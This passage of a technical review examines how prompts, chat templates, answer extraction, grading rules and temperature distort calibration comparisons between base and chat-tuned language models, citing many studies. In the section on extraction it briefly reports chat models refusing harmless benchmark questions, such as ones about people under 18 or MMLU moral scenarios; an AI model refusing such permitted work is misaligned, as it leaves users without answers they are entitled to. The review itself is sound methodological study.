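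Solved examples can also affect the style of a model's answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore gives its base models two versions of a three-example prompt. Both have the same content, but only one keeps the lists and other formatting marks.

### Why examples make a base model look better calibrated

Kadavath and colleagues found that the calibration of base models depends a good deal on the question format. BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, lists the options without letters by default, so the model has to write out its chosen option in full. Calibration was worse in this format than with lettered options, where each answer is a single token. With lettered options, the base models were usually well calibrated without examples and better calibrated with five. For P(True), examples mainly improved calibration and changed AUROC less,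 so they seem to have corrected the models' level of confidence more than their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, explain how this can happen. They split the probability of an answer letter $y$ to a question $x$ into two factors:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

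Here $F$ is the format in which the reply starts directly with a letter. Suppose a base model gives A a probability of 0.80 among replies in this format, but uses the format only 30% of the time. Its confidence in A is then 0.80 × 0.30, or 0.24. If it is right on 80% of such questions, it looks 56 points underconfident. Examples that raise $p(F \mid x)$ close to 1 bring its confidence close to 0.80, although the probability of A among replies in this format has not changed.

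He and colleagues saw this pattern in Llama and Llama 2 base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On MMLU without examples, the four answer letters had a low total probability and the models were underconfident. With five examples, that total rose and ECE fell clearly. Ending the prompt with an open bracket, so that a letter was the obvious next token, narrowed the difference. Rescaling the letters' probabilities to sum to one should also help, because $p(F \mid x)$ cancels out.

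Without solved examples, a base model can therefore look worse calibrated than it should, which makes the tuned model look better by comparison. He and colleagues report that the tuned model had the lower ECE on some tasks for this reason. This may also explain why tuning roughly halved ECE for two Qwen2.5 models in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, which used no solved examples. But that paper's confidence measure was only approximate, so the cause could be different.

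### Examples have mixed effects on tuned models

The tuned models that He and colleagues tested, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, were overconfident with and without examples. In a plain prompt, five examples hardly changed their calibration. When the researchers put the questions into a conversation format, examples improved calibration, but only to about the level of the plain prompt.

In other results, the effect of solved examples varies by dataset. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023), Llama-2-Chat-7B's ECE on one dataset fell from 0.164 with no examples to 0.127 with eight. On another, it rose from 0.165 with no examples to 0.218 with one, then fell to 0.172 with eight. The base model's results were also mixed, with eight examples lowering its ECE from 0.102 to 0.053 on one dataset and raising it from 0.044 to 0.083 on another.

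Newer work also finds that solved examples don't reliably help. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) reports that adding examples generally improves accuracy, but calibration error changes erratically and sometimes increases. *FewMMBench* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, found that examples lowered the average probability of correct predictions in both tuned and untuned models.

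The effect of adding examples can also depend on the choice of score. In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024), more examples reduced ECE but not a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The paper's explanation is that examples help with questions the model can answer but may also raise its confidence on questions it can't.

Researchers who give a tuned model solved examples must also choose whether to write them into the prompt or present them as earlier turns of the chat. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested both options with two examples on ARC-Easy. With the examples written into the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell to 0.366 under one of four wordings. Presenting them as chat turns removed the drop. The experiment measured accuracy, but such a large fall would distort almost any calibration score.

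### How much the chat template adds

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of the chat template from the effect of tuning by running three conditions on MMLU: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. The table gives the ECE of the letter probabilities.

| Model | Base, plain | Tuned, plain | Tuned, template | Added by tuning | Added by template |
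|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.197 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.074 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.322 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.120 | 0.023 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.131 | 0.027 |

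On average, tuning added 13.1 percentage points of ECE and the template added another 2.7, about a sixth of the total increase. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 more with the template, so falling accuracy cannot explain the higher ECE.

The models vary widely around the average. The template accounts for about half of the increase in the two Llama models and for 1% in Qwen3 4B. A researcher who had tested only Llama 3.1 70B would have concluded that the template harmed calibration more than the training did.

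The individual template effects are also uncertain. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies in this experiment are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had only 285 questions. An effect of two or three points in one model could easily be chance with so few questions, although all six effects are in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. The chat prompt also changed the wording, from describing a question "with answer" to asking the model to answer it, so the last column includes any effect of that change.

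None of the three prompts contained solved examples, which could have put the base models at a disadvantage, but this probably made little difference here. One option in four is right, so a base model that gave the four letters a total probability of only 0.40 would have an average confidence of 0.10 per option and an ECE of at least 0.15. All six base models had an ECE well below 0.15.

The template's share depends on the readout. These are the averages over the same six pairs:

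| Readout | Base, plain | Added by tuning | Added by template | Template's share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.027 | 17% |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.176 | 0.016 | 8% |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.156 | 0.059 | 28% |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.113 | 0.048 | 30% |

With P(True), the template lowered the error in three of the six tuned models, for example from 0.280 to 0.233 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 3 4B it raised the error from 0.578 to 0.655. Because the effect varies by model, one can't correct a published result for the template by subtracting a fixed amount.

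Huang and colleagues also tested tuned models with and without the template on free-form factual questions. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a length-normalized token confidence of at least 0.95. The base Llama 3 8B made 18 such errors when prompted with two solved examples. The tuned version made 637 with its template and 108 with a bare prompt, so removing the template eliminated 85% of the increase over the base model. The reduction was 66% for Qwen3 8B and 49% for Mistral 7B. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model's weights account for most of the overconfidence.

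Neither reading is reliable. The paper describes the bare prompt as identical to the base model's, but the version in its appendix has no solved examples and doesn't ask for a short answer. Kim and Kang showed that asking for a short answer can raise token confidence by itself, so the instruction may account for part of the template's apparent effect. The counts are also inconsistent, with the tuned Qwen3 8B making 1,768 confident errors in the main results and 924 in this experiment. In a breakdown in the appendix, the tuned models are more accurate than the base models, which is the reverse of the main results.

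### The missing condition: a base model in the template

Both teams left out a fourth condition, the base model inside the chat template. Without it, the split between training and template depends on the order in which we make the two changes. Let $t$ be the ECE that the template would have added to the base models of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. The total increase is then

$$0.158 = 0.131 + 0.027 = t + (0.158 - t)$$

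The middle expression changes the training first and the template second. The right-hand expression changes the template first, so its second term is the effect of tuning when both models use the template. If $t$ were 0.027, the order would not matter. If $t$ were 0.10, tuning would add only 0.058 inside the template, and most of the gap would come from a format that also worsens base models' calibration. If $t$ were zero, the template would worsen calibration only in tuned models, presumably because post-training had made them more confident when responding to it.

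On the same plain prompt, the tuned models are worse calibrated than the base models, so there is a gap even without the template. Adding the template makes calibration somewhat worse for most of the tuned models. The three conditions don't establish whether tuning harms calibration as much with the template, which is how people use these models, or whether the template's effect is itself a result of post-training.

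Researchers on other topics have run all four conditions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted people's choices in bargaining and other games. With each model in its usual format, the base model won 9.7 times for every win by the tuned one. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 with both in plain text and 5.3 to 1 with both in the template. Base models therefore still won more often when the formats matched, but the usual formats nearly doubled the ratio. This result concerns predicting people's choices and may not carry over to calibration.

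A chat template has little effect on some base models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured how firmly models kept to an answer when someone suggested another, using logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The template usually changed the answer's lead in a base model by less than half a logit, a factor of at most about 1.6 in the odds. In Llama 3.1's base model, the lead fell by up to 1.3 logits, a factor of about 3.7. Llama also showed the largest relative template effect in the calibration results, so the missing condition would be most useful for that family.

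Other base models fail altogether on chat-formatted prompts. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base responded to them with gibberish. A poor calibration score from a model in that state would reveal little about its knowledge. Shapira and colleagues guarded against this by dropping any pair in which either model put, on average, less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers. A calibration study could apply the same rule to the answer letters.

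### Whose answer is it?

The template also assigns each piece of text to a speaker. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether the speaker affects the model's confidence by placing an answer either in the assistant's turn, as the model's own, or in the user's. They did this for all four options of each MMLU question and asked the tuned model how likely each one was to be correct.

Models were more confident in "their own" answers by an average of 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 points with a stated percentage and 26.8 points with a stated phrase. ECE was higher by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points respectively. The differences all had the same sign but varied greatly in size. For stated percentages, the difference in confidence was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 in Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points. The open models also showed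 it on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options.

Only one of the four options is right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the readout, the total was roughly 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answers, and 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own. Models were overconfident in both cases, but less so about the user's answers. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

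The size of the effect is harder to attribute to ownership alone, because the prompts also differed in two other ways. The follow-up question referred to "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's turn, but to "the answer" when it was in the user's turn. The user-turn version also had no earlier assistant turn. A test that changed only the speaker would better isolate the effect of ownership.

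Whether answers are presented as the tuned model's own or as the user's can decide how it compares with base models. With stated phrases, the base models had an average ECE of 0.340. The tuned models did clearly worse on answers presented as their own (0.501) and clearly better on answers presented as the user's (0.240). A plain prompt has no speakers, so it is unclear which chat version is its proper counterpart. Researchers should report both results, or at least state which version produced the published figure.

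### Asking the same question in other words

The wording of a question can vary even when the format is fixed, and Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that wording matters more for a tuned model than for a base model. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each model answered every question 12 times. In one condition, the researchers used the same wording all 12 times. In others, they used several paraphrases, up to a maximum of six, each answered twice.

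They then measured how much the 12 answers differed in meaning and used this spread to predict whether an answer was right. They call the resulting AUROC "calibration", although AUROC does not measure overconfidence.

| Questions | Model | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Base | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| TriviaQA | Chat | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | Base | 0.778 | 0.779 |
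| Natural Questions | Chat | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model, but it raised the chat model's AUROC by 4 to 5 points, which closed about half of the gap between the two models. A comparison using only one wording would have made post-training look about twice as harmful.

Cox and colleagues suggest that post-training makes a model overfit to particular wordings. As evidence, they measured the share of variation in answers that lies between paraphrases. With two paraphrases of TriviaQA questions, that share was 38.0% for the chat model and 34.0% for the base model, compared with 16.7% for an ideal model that ignored wording. With six paraphrases, the two models were almost equal, at 53.5% and 52.8%. The chat model may also have gained from paraphrasing because it tends to repeat itself, so a new wording was the easiest way to get a different answer. A single pair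 of 7-billion-parameter models is too little evidence to settle this, but averaging over several paraphrases is an easy precaution in any comparison.

### Matched prompts or natural prompts

Giving both models the same prompt is the only way to attribute a difference to their weights. *LLM DNA* (2025), which compares models by their responses to a common set of prompts, argues that leaving out the chat template is fairer for this reason. The drawback is that a plain prompt lacks the format the tuned model learned in post-training, and few people use the model without that format.

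The plain prompt may not handicap tuned models, however. In the MMLU experiment, they lost only 1.1 points of accuracy without the template. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), the template lowered accuracy for all six models tested, using one solved example and a sample of 200 mathematics problems.

Giving the base model solved examples and the tuned model a chat template tests each as its users would normally prompt it. This is the right way to measure how calibration changes from a base model to a finished assistant. But it reveals little about what causes the change, because solved examples can improve the base model's calibration, while the chat template and who is presented as giving the answer can inflate the tuned model's confidence.

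The sensible course is to report both. Five runs on the same questions, with the same solved examples wherever there are any, are enough:

| Run | Model | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base | Plain, few-shot |
| 2 | Tuned | The same as run 1 |
| 3 | Base | Chat template, with the examples as earlier turns |
| 4 | Tuned | The same as run 3 |
| 5 | Tuned | Chat template with an instruction and no examples |

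Runs 1 and 5 are the natural comparison. Runs 1 and 2 isolate the effect of chat tuning when both models get plain-text prompts, and runs 3 and 4 isolate it when both get the chat template. If the calibration gap is similar in both of these matched comparisons, the researcher can attribute it to the weights with some confidence. If it appears only between runs 1 and 5, the published claim should be about the prompt and the model together.

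For each run, the study should report the total probability the model assigns to the answer letters, so that readers can see whether it was answering in the expected form. If run 3 fails that check, the study can still report the plain comparison but should not claim that the result holds with the chat template.

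## Extracting and grading answers when base models ignore the format

Even with matched prompts, the experimenter has to turn each model's text into an answer, a confidence and a grade of right or wrong. A program usually finds the answer, finds the stated confidence if the study uses one, groups different wordings of the same answer if the study draws repeated samples, and checks the answer against a reference. Base and chat-tuned models tend to fail in different ways, so the program may discard or misgrade more of one model's answers than the other's.

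### From raw output to scored row

Kim and Kang publish their extraction rules in full. They prompt the model for one line starting with "Guess:" and another starting with "Probability:". The program takes the first text after "Guess:" as the answer or, without that label, the first line that isn't a label. It takes the number after "Probability:" as the confidence or, failing that, the first number between 0 and 1 anywhere in the output. The program drops the row if either is missing. The table shows how these rules apply to invented replies to the *Frankenstein* question.

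| Model | Output | Row |
|---|---|---|
| Either | "Guess: Mary Shelley", then "Probability: 0.9" | Mary Shelley, 0.9 |
| Base | "Guess: Mary Shelley", then "The question is: Who wrote *Dracula*?" | Dropped, although the answer is right |
| Base | The instruction again, including "(0.0 to 1.0)" | The instruction as the answer, possibly with a confidence of 0.0 |
| Chat-tuned | "Guess: Mary Shelley", then "Probability:" with the number in bold | Mary Shelley, 0.9, if the program can fall back on any number |
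| Chat-tuned | "Great question! The author is Mary Shelley." | Dropped |
| Chat-tuned | A refusal | Dropped |

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) gives examples of base models continuing a prompt. When the prompt described a student's problem and asked for a solution, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B added another question about the student, and the base version of Gemma 3 12B added a note about how the solution would be graded. Base models also often returned nothing when a coding prompt ended with the mark that closes a block of code.

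Answers from chat-tuned models can be just as hard to extract. In *MultiLoKo* (2025), a question set in 31 languages, base models with five solved examples were much better than chat models at giving only a short answer. Some chat models wrote full sentences, put "answer is" before the answer, or refused harmless questions about people under 18. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) reports refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and long explanations from Llama 2 13B that contained both permitted labels, "good" and "bad". Newer models still have trouble with formats. In one test in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to produce the structure requested in the prompt in 692 of 1,066 attempts.

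Bold text caused two problems for Kim and Kang. Their program fell back on the first available number for 331 of 19,604 rows, mostly because Ministral-3-8B had put the probability in bold. It also left asterisks around 342 of that model's 3,837 answers. The grader ignores punctuation, so the asterisks didn't affect the verdicts, but the researchers' measurements of token confidence included them.

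Studies that use sampling confidence must also decide how to treat unreadable samples. Suppose a base model gives ten samples, four of them unreadable, and five of the other six name Mary Shelley. The model's confidence in that answer is 5/6, or 0.83, if the study excludes the unreadable samples, and 5/10, or 0.50, if it includes them in the total.

### Parse rates and the answers that go missing

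The parse rate is the share of outputs from which the program can extract an answer and, where needed, a confidence. Kim and Kang asked the base and chat-tuned versions of five models the same 3,972 questions.

| Model | Parse rate, chat-tuned | Parse rate, base |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98.1% | 36.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 96.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 93.0% |
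| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.8% | 97.1% |

The base version of Ministral-3-8B therefore has only about 470 usable answers across four datasets. The smaller effect of scoring context in base models, described earlier, is based partly on this small sample.

The prompt may explain some of the difference between families. The researchers used the chat template that comes with the two Qwen base models but gave the other three models plain text. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included instructions. None of the prompts included a solved example. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of bar-exam questions, found far fewer parse failures in Llama 2 and Llama 3 when the prompt included one.

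A strict rule can also make a chat-tuned model appear to ignore the format as often as a base model does. When Kim and Kang asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 and required the "Probability:" label, only 25.9% of the parsed rows for chat-tuned Llama-3-8B remained, compared with at least 99.1% for each of the other four models.

Dropping failed rows causes selection, because the remaining questions may differ from the missing ones. We can calculate how much this could matter. If a share $r$ of the rows survive and a share $a$ of those are correct, the accuracy $A$ on all the questions must satisfy

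$$ra \;\le\; A \;\le\; ra + (1 - r)$$

The lower limit counts every missing question as wrong, and the upper limit counts them all as right. If the surviving 15.8% of rows for base Llama-3-8B were 70% correct, the lower limit would be 0.158 × 0.70, or 11%, and the upper limit would be 11% plus the missing 84.2%, or 95%.

Overconfidence is even more uncertain, because the confidence on the missing rows could also be anything from 0 to 1. If average confidence exceeds accuracy by $g$ among the surviving rows, the difference over all rows lies between $rg - (1-r)$ and $rg + (1-r)$. The table uses an assumed accuracy of 70% and an assumed average confidence of 80% among the surviving rows, so $g$ is 10 points.

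| Parse rate | Accuracy on all questions | Confidence minus accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 11.9% | 8% to 96% | −87 to +89 |
| 15.8% | 11% to 95% | −83 to +86 |
| 36.9% | 26% to 89% | −59 to +67 |
| 93.0% | 65% to 72% | +2 to +16 |
| 97.1% | 68% to 71% | +7 to +13 |

At the three lowest parse rates, the data can't establish whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on the full set. The sign of the difference $g$ is certain only if the parse rate $r$ is greater than $1/(1+g)$, which is about 91% for a 10-point difference.

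These are worst-case bounds, and researchers can often narrow them. If an output has an answer but no probability, they can still grade it, which leaves only the confidence unknown. They can also grade a random sample of the dropped outputs by hand. In the Llama example, if 60 of 100 sampled outputs were right, the estimated accuracy on all questions would be about 62%, give or take 8 points. Hand grading works only for outputs that contain an answer.

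The missing rows may not be typical. Chat-tuned Ministral-3-8B had its lowest parse rate, 89.8%, on TruthfulQA, because long answers often reached the 32-token limit before the probability line. The rule therefore removed mainly questions that drew long answers. If a base model loses mostly hard questions and its chat-tuned version loses almost none, the base model's average comes from an easier set of questions. Comparing the models only on questions that both answered in a usable form removes that difference, but the result then applies only to those questions.

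### Parse rates in small chat models

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, recorded parse rates in an audit of 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used five datasets and five prompt wordings, with 500 questions for each combination. After each answer, they asked the model for a confidence between 0 and 1. They excluded a combination from the stated-confidence averages if their program could read fewer than 80% of the replies.

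For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the parse rate ranged from 0.2% to 100%. One prompt wording fell below the threshold on all five datasets, while the others usually passed. An overall average of 60% to 70% would have hidden this difference. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, the failing wording's parse rate rose from 20.6% to 77.6% on a set of science questions, but only from 4.6% to 13.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

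Missing replies probably don't explain the overconfidence they found on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. Their five main chat-tuned models stated an average confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. At least 80% of each model's replies could be parsed, so the missing ones could not reverse a difference that large. Moving that 80% threshold to 70% or 90% changed each model's average by at most two points.

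The audit can't show whether base models do worse, because Karmakar and Chatterjee used their five base models only in exploratory analyses.

### When the first token disagrees with the written answer

Reading the probabilities of the answer letters avoids parsing, but the most likely letter may differ from the answer the model would write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two in six chat-tuned models. They took the most likely option letter as the first-token answer. They then let the model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option it chose. For MMLU, they instructed the model to give only a single letter.

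| Chat-tuned model | Disagreement on MMLU | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Some of the disagreement came from refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but it still assigned probabilities to the four letters, so the first-token method recorded an answer each time. This model's disagreement reached 66.2% on opinion-survey questions. Telling the models to start with a letter reduced the problem for most but didn't remove it. When the prompt included a dummy example that ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time.

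A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that Gemma 7B's first-token and written answers disagreed on 56.8% of MMLU questions. The model's accuracy was 30.2% when graded by first token and 50.8% when graded by written answer. Written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers reordered the options, except in Mistral 7B, where the two usually agreed.

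These results concern chat-tuned models only. A base model that has seen several solved examples will usually produce a letter next, so its letter probabilities describe what it is about to write. If a chat-tuned model is about to write "Sure", its letter probabilities describe a reply it was unlikely to give. If the first-token method also understates the chat-tuned model's accuracy, it can make the model look more overconfident than it is.

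Later work shows that the problem depends heavily on the prompt. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found that chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B put a valid letter first on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that the same model put a valid label first 99.8% of the time when asked which of two responses was better. Researchers therefore can't take this rate from another study.

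The first token can also match a valid label without being the model's answer. The A in "A possible answer could be C" is an article, and some responses start with one label and then support the other. Across four models, Villuri and colleagues found such reversals in 0% to 5.5% of responses that started with a valid label.

### Grading rules and the length of the answer

For free-text answers, the grading rule can change both accuracy and calibration. Exact match requires the answer to equal a reference after the program removes differences in capitals and punctuation. Containment, Kim and Kang's default, also accepts an answer that contains the reference or is contained in it. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and reference share in the same order. Its recall is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the reference, its precision is the length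 divided by the number of words in the answer, and F1 combines the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table grades five possible answers against the reference "Mary Shelley".

| Answer | Exact match | Containment | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | Right | Right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The novel *Frankenstein* was written by Mary Shelley | Wrong | Right | 0.40 | 1.00 |
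| Shelley | Wrong | Right | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Percy Shelley | Wrong | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Percy Shelley or Mary Shelley | Wrong | Right | 0.57 | 1.00 |

A study that accepts any F1 of at least 0.5 will mark "Percy Shelley" right and the correct full sentence wrong. Containment and recall mark the sentence right but also accept an answer that names two people. This could favour a base model that continues past its answer, if the program keeps the extra text.

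Kim and Kang graded their chat-tuned models' answers by both exact match and containment on three datasets. They left out TruthfulQA, where fewer than 5% of answers matched exactly. Average accuracy was 49.3% under containment and 38.7% under exact match. The models' confidence stayed the same, so switching to exact match added 10.6 points to their measured overconfidence.

The grading rule also affected the comparison between stated and token confidence. When the researchers measured token confidence after the plain question, switching to exact match changed the difference between the two ECEs by 0.181. Exact match lowered accuracy, which raised the ECE of stated confidence because it was already above accuracy, and lowered the ECE of token confidence because it was mostly below. When they measured token confidence in the prompt that had produced the answer, both were above accuracy, and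 the difference changed by only 0.005. The difference in AUROC changed by about 0.03 in either case.

Exact-match grading would penalize a chat-tuned model that answers in a sentence more than a base model that gives only a name. The chat-tuned model's measured accuracy would fall because of its style, making the model look overconfident.

Length can distort AUROC too. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested seven grading rules with four models, four datasets and eight measures of uncertainty. They showed that random grading errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, whereas errors related to the uncertainty measure bias it. Both whole-answer probability and ROUGE-L F1 penalise long answers. A long correct answer can therefore get low confidence and be graded wrong, which makes the confidence measure look better than it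 is. Answer length alone was a competitive measure of uncertainty under several common grading rules, but it ranked last when another language model graded the answers.

Santilli and colleagues compared graders with human verdicts on 450 answers and found that model graders agreed best with the humans and depended least on answer length. They still recommend checking a grader against human verdicts on each new task. Using the same model to grade answers and measure confidence could introduce another error shared by both measurements.

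### What each remedy distorts

Researchers have five common ways to deal with outputs that don't fit the format.

| Remedy | What the experimenter does | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer slot | Starts the reply with text such as "The correct option is:" | Changes the context and may prevent a refusal or reasoning |
| Constrained decoding | Allows only permitted answers | Records an answer even when the model has not settled on one |
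| Scoring listed options | Compares the options' probabilities without generating text | Can hide that the model was about to write something else |
| Second model as extractor | Has another model identify the answer in the text | May turn a vague or wrong answer into a right one |
| Counting failures as errors | Marks every unreadable output wrong | Treats ignoring the format as lack of knowledge |

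A forced answer slot works well for many chat-tuned models. In Cappelletti and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a fixed opening phrase raised the share of valid first tokens from 9.5% to 99.3%. For Phi-4, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%. The phrase also lowered Llama's adaptive calibration error, a relative of ECE that uses bins of equal size, from 0.206 to 0.129. That drop is about as large as the rise in ECE in the GPT-4 charts, though the measures differ. Adding the phrase for only one of the two models could therefore create or hide a gap of that size.

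Constrained decoding is most useful after the model has finished reasoning. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five chat-tuned models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but graded the answers with a program that expected a letter at the start. Average accuracy was 14.2%, compared with 79.6% for prompts that didn't ask for reasoning. Searching the same text for phrases such as "Final answer:" raised accuracy to 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of the reasoning and allowing only the letters A to D raised it to 80.8%.

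A constraint at the start of the reply is riskier. Villuri and colleagues asked models to choose between two responses, then swapped the order and asked again. For 924 pairs, the model would not have started with a label both times. When forced to choose at once, the models picked the same position in both orders for 89.7% of these pairs, nearly always the first, compared with 47.5% when they could write before choosing. Overall accuracy hardly changed in most tests, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Results from Proskurina and colleagues suggest that constraining a stated confidence to be a number carries a similar risk.

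Scoring listed options suits base models because it doesn't require them to stop after the answer, but the results still depend on details of the set-up. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that studies differ in whether they treat the space before an answer letter as a separate token. Studies also differ in whether they rescale the options' probabilities to sum to one. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that rescaling changed ECE by 0.149 on average across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. In the most extreme case, it reduced ECE from 0.891 to 0.066.

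Rescaling can also make a meaningless score look normal. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed chat-tuned models a multiple-choice question, then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Three Qwen3 models nearly always started by answering the multiple-choice question itself with a letter, and one of them typically assigned the five numbers a total probability of about 3 in a quadrillion. The rescaled forecasts had an average AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average AUROC to 0.62, but the forecasts still had a slightly worse Brier score than always forecasting 50%.

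A low total is a warning, but it doesn't always make the score useless. Guo and colleagues also tested P(True) as implemented in lm-polygraph, a software library for measuring uncertainty. The library uses the probability of "True" as the score, although the models tended to write the label "(A" or "(B" instead. On TriviaQA, this score had an average AUROC of 0.473. Dividing the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False" raised the AUROC to 0.860, even though both words were extremely unlikely. Experimenters who report the total should therefore also check whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

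A second model can cope with varied wording, but its accuracy needs testing. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues found that simple string matching identified the chosen option in 55% of survey answers. Mistral 7B managed 35% without training for this task, 72% when given four examples, and 99% after training on 1,000 labelled answers. The training data came from chat-tuned models, so this accuracy may not hold for a base model's output. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, warn that model-based extractors make systematic errors. The instructions can cause some of these errors. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), the prompt tells the second model to "choose the closest option" if the answer is imperfect or incomplete, which could cause a poor answer to be counted as correct.

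Counting failures as errors, as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* does, keeps every question in the test. This makes sense if a user couldn't use an unreadable answer, but it measures a base model's knowledge poorly. It also leaves the failed rows without a confidence. Giving them a confidence of zero would make them perfectly calibrated, since the program has already marked them wrong. If 84.2% of rows failed and the rest were overconfident by 10 points, ECE could drop to about 0.016, and the model would look well calibrated mainly because it had ignored the format.

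For multiple-choice questions, the safest method is to score the listed options after the same opening phrase for both models and report the options' total probability. For free-text answers, researchers should adjust the prompt on a separate set of questions until both models have a high parse rate, then use the same extraction and grading rules for both. They should publish the parse rate for each model and dataset and compare the models on the questions where both gave usable answers. If most of the base model's answers are still unusable, they should report the bounds alongside its calibration score.

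## Sampling temperature and sharpened probabilities

Even if both models get the same prompt, extraction rules and grading, the temperature can still make one look more confident than the other. A language model gives each possible next token a score, or logit, $z_i$. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature $T$:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

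A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures sharpen them, until at 0 the most likely token gets all the probability. Higher temperatures flatten them towards equal shares. Applying a temperature $T$ is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one, so an experimenter who has only the option probabilities can still apply any temperature.

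Researchers use temperature for two purposes. They choose a sampling temperature before the model generates text, usually to control how varied the text is. They estimate a fitted temperature afterwards, using questions with known answers, to correct the model's confidence so that it is closer to its accuracy.

The table applies several temperatures to a question with four possible answers.

| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
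|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.366 | 0.267 | 0.199 | 0.169 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| 0.7 | 0.666 | 0.216 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.162 | 0.037 | 0.017 |
| 0.4 | 0.855 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.007 |

### Choosing a sampling temperature

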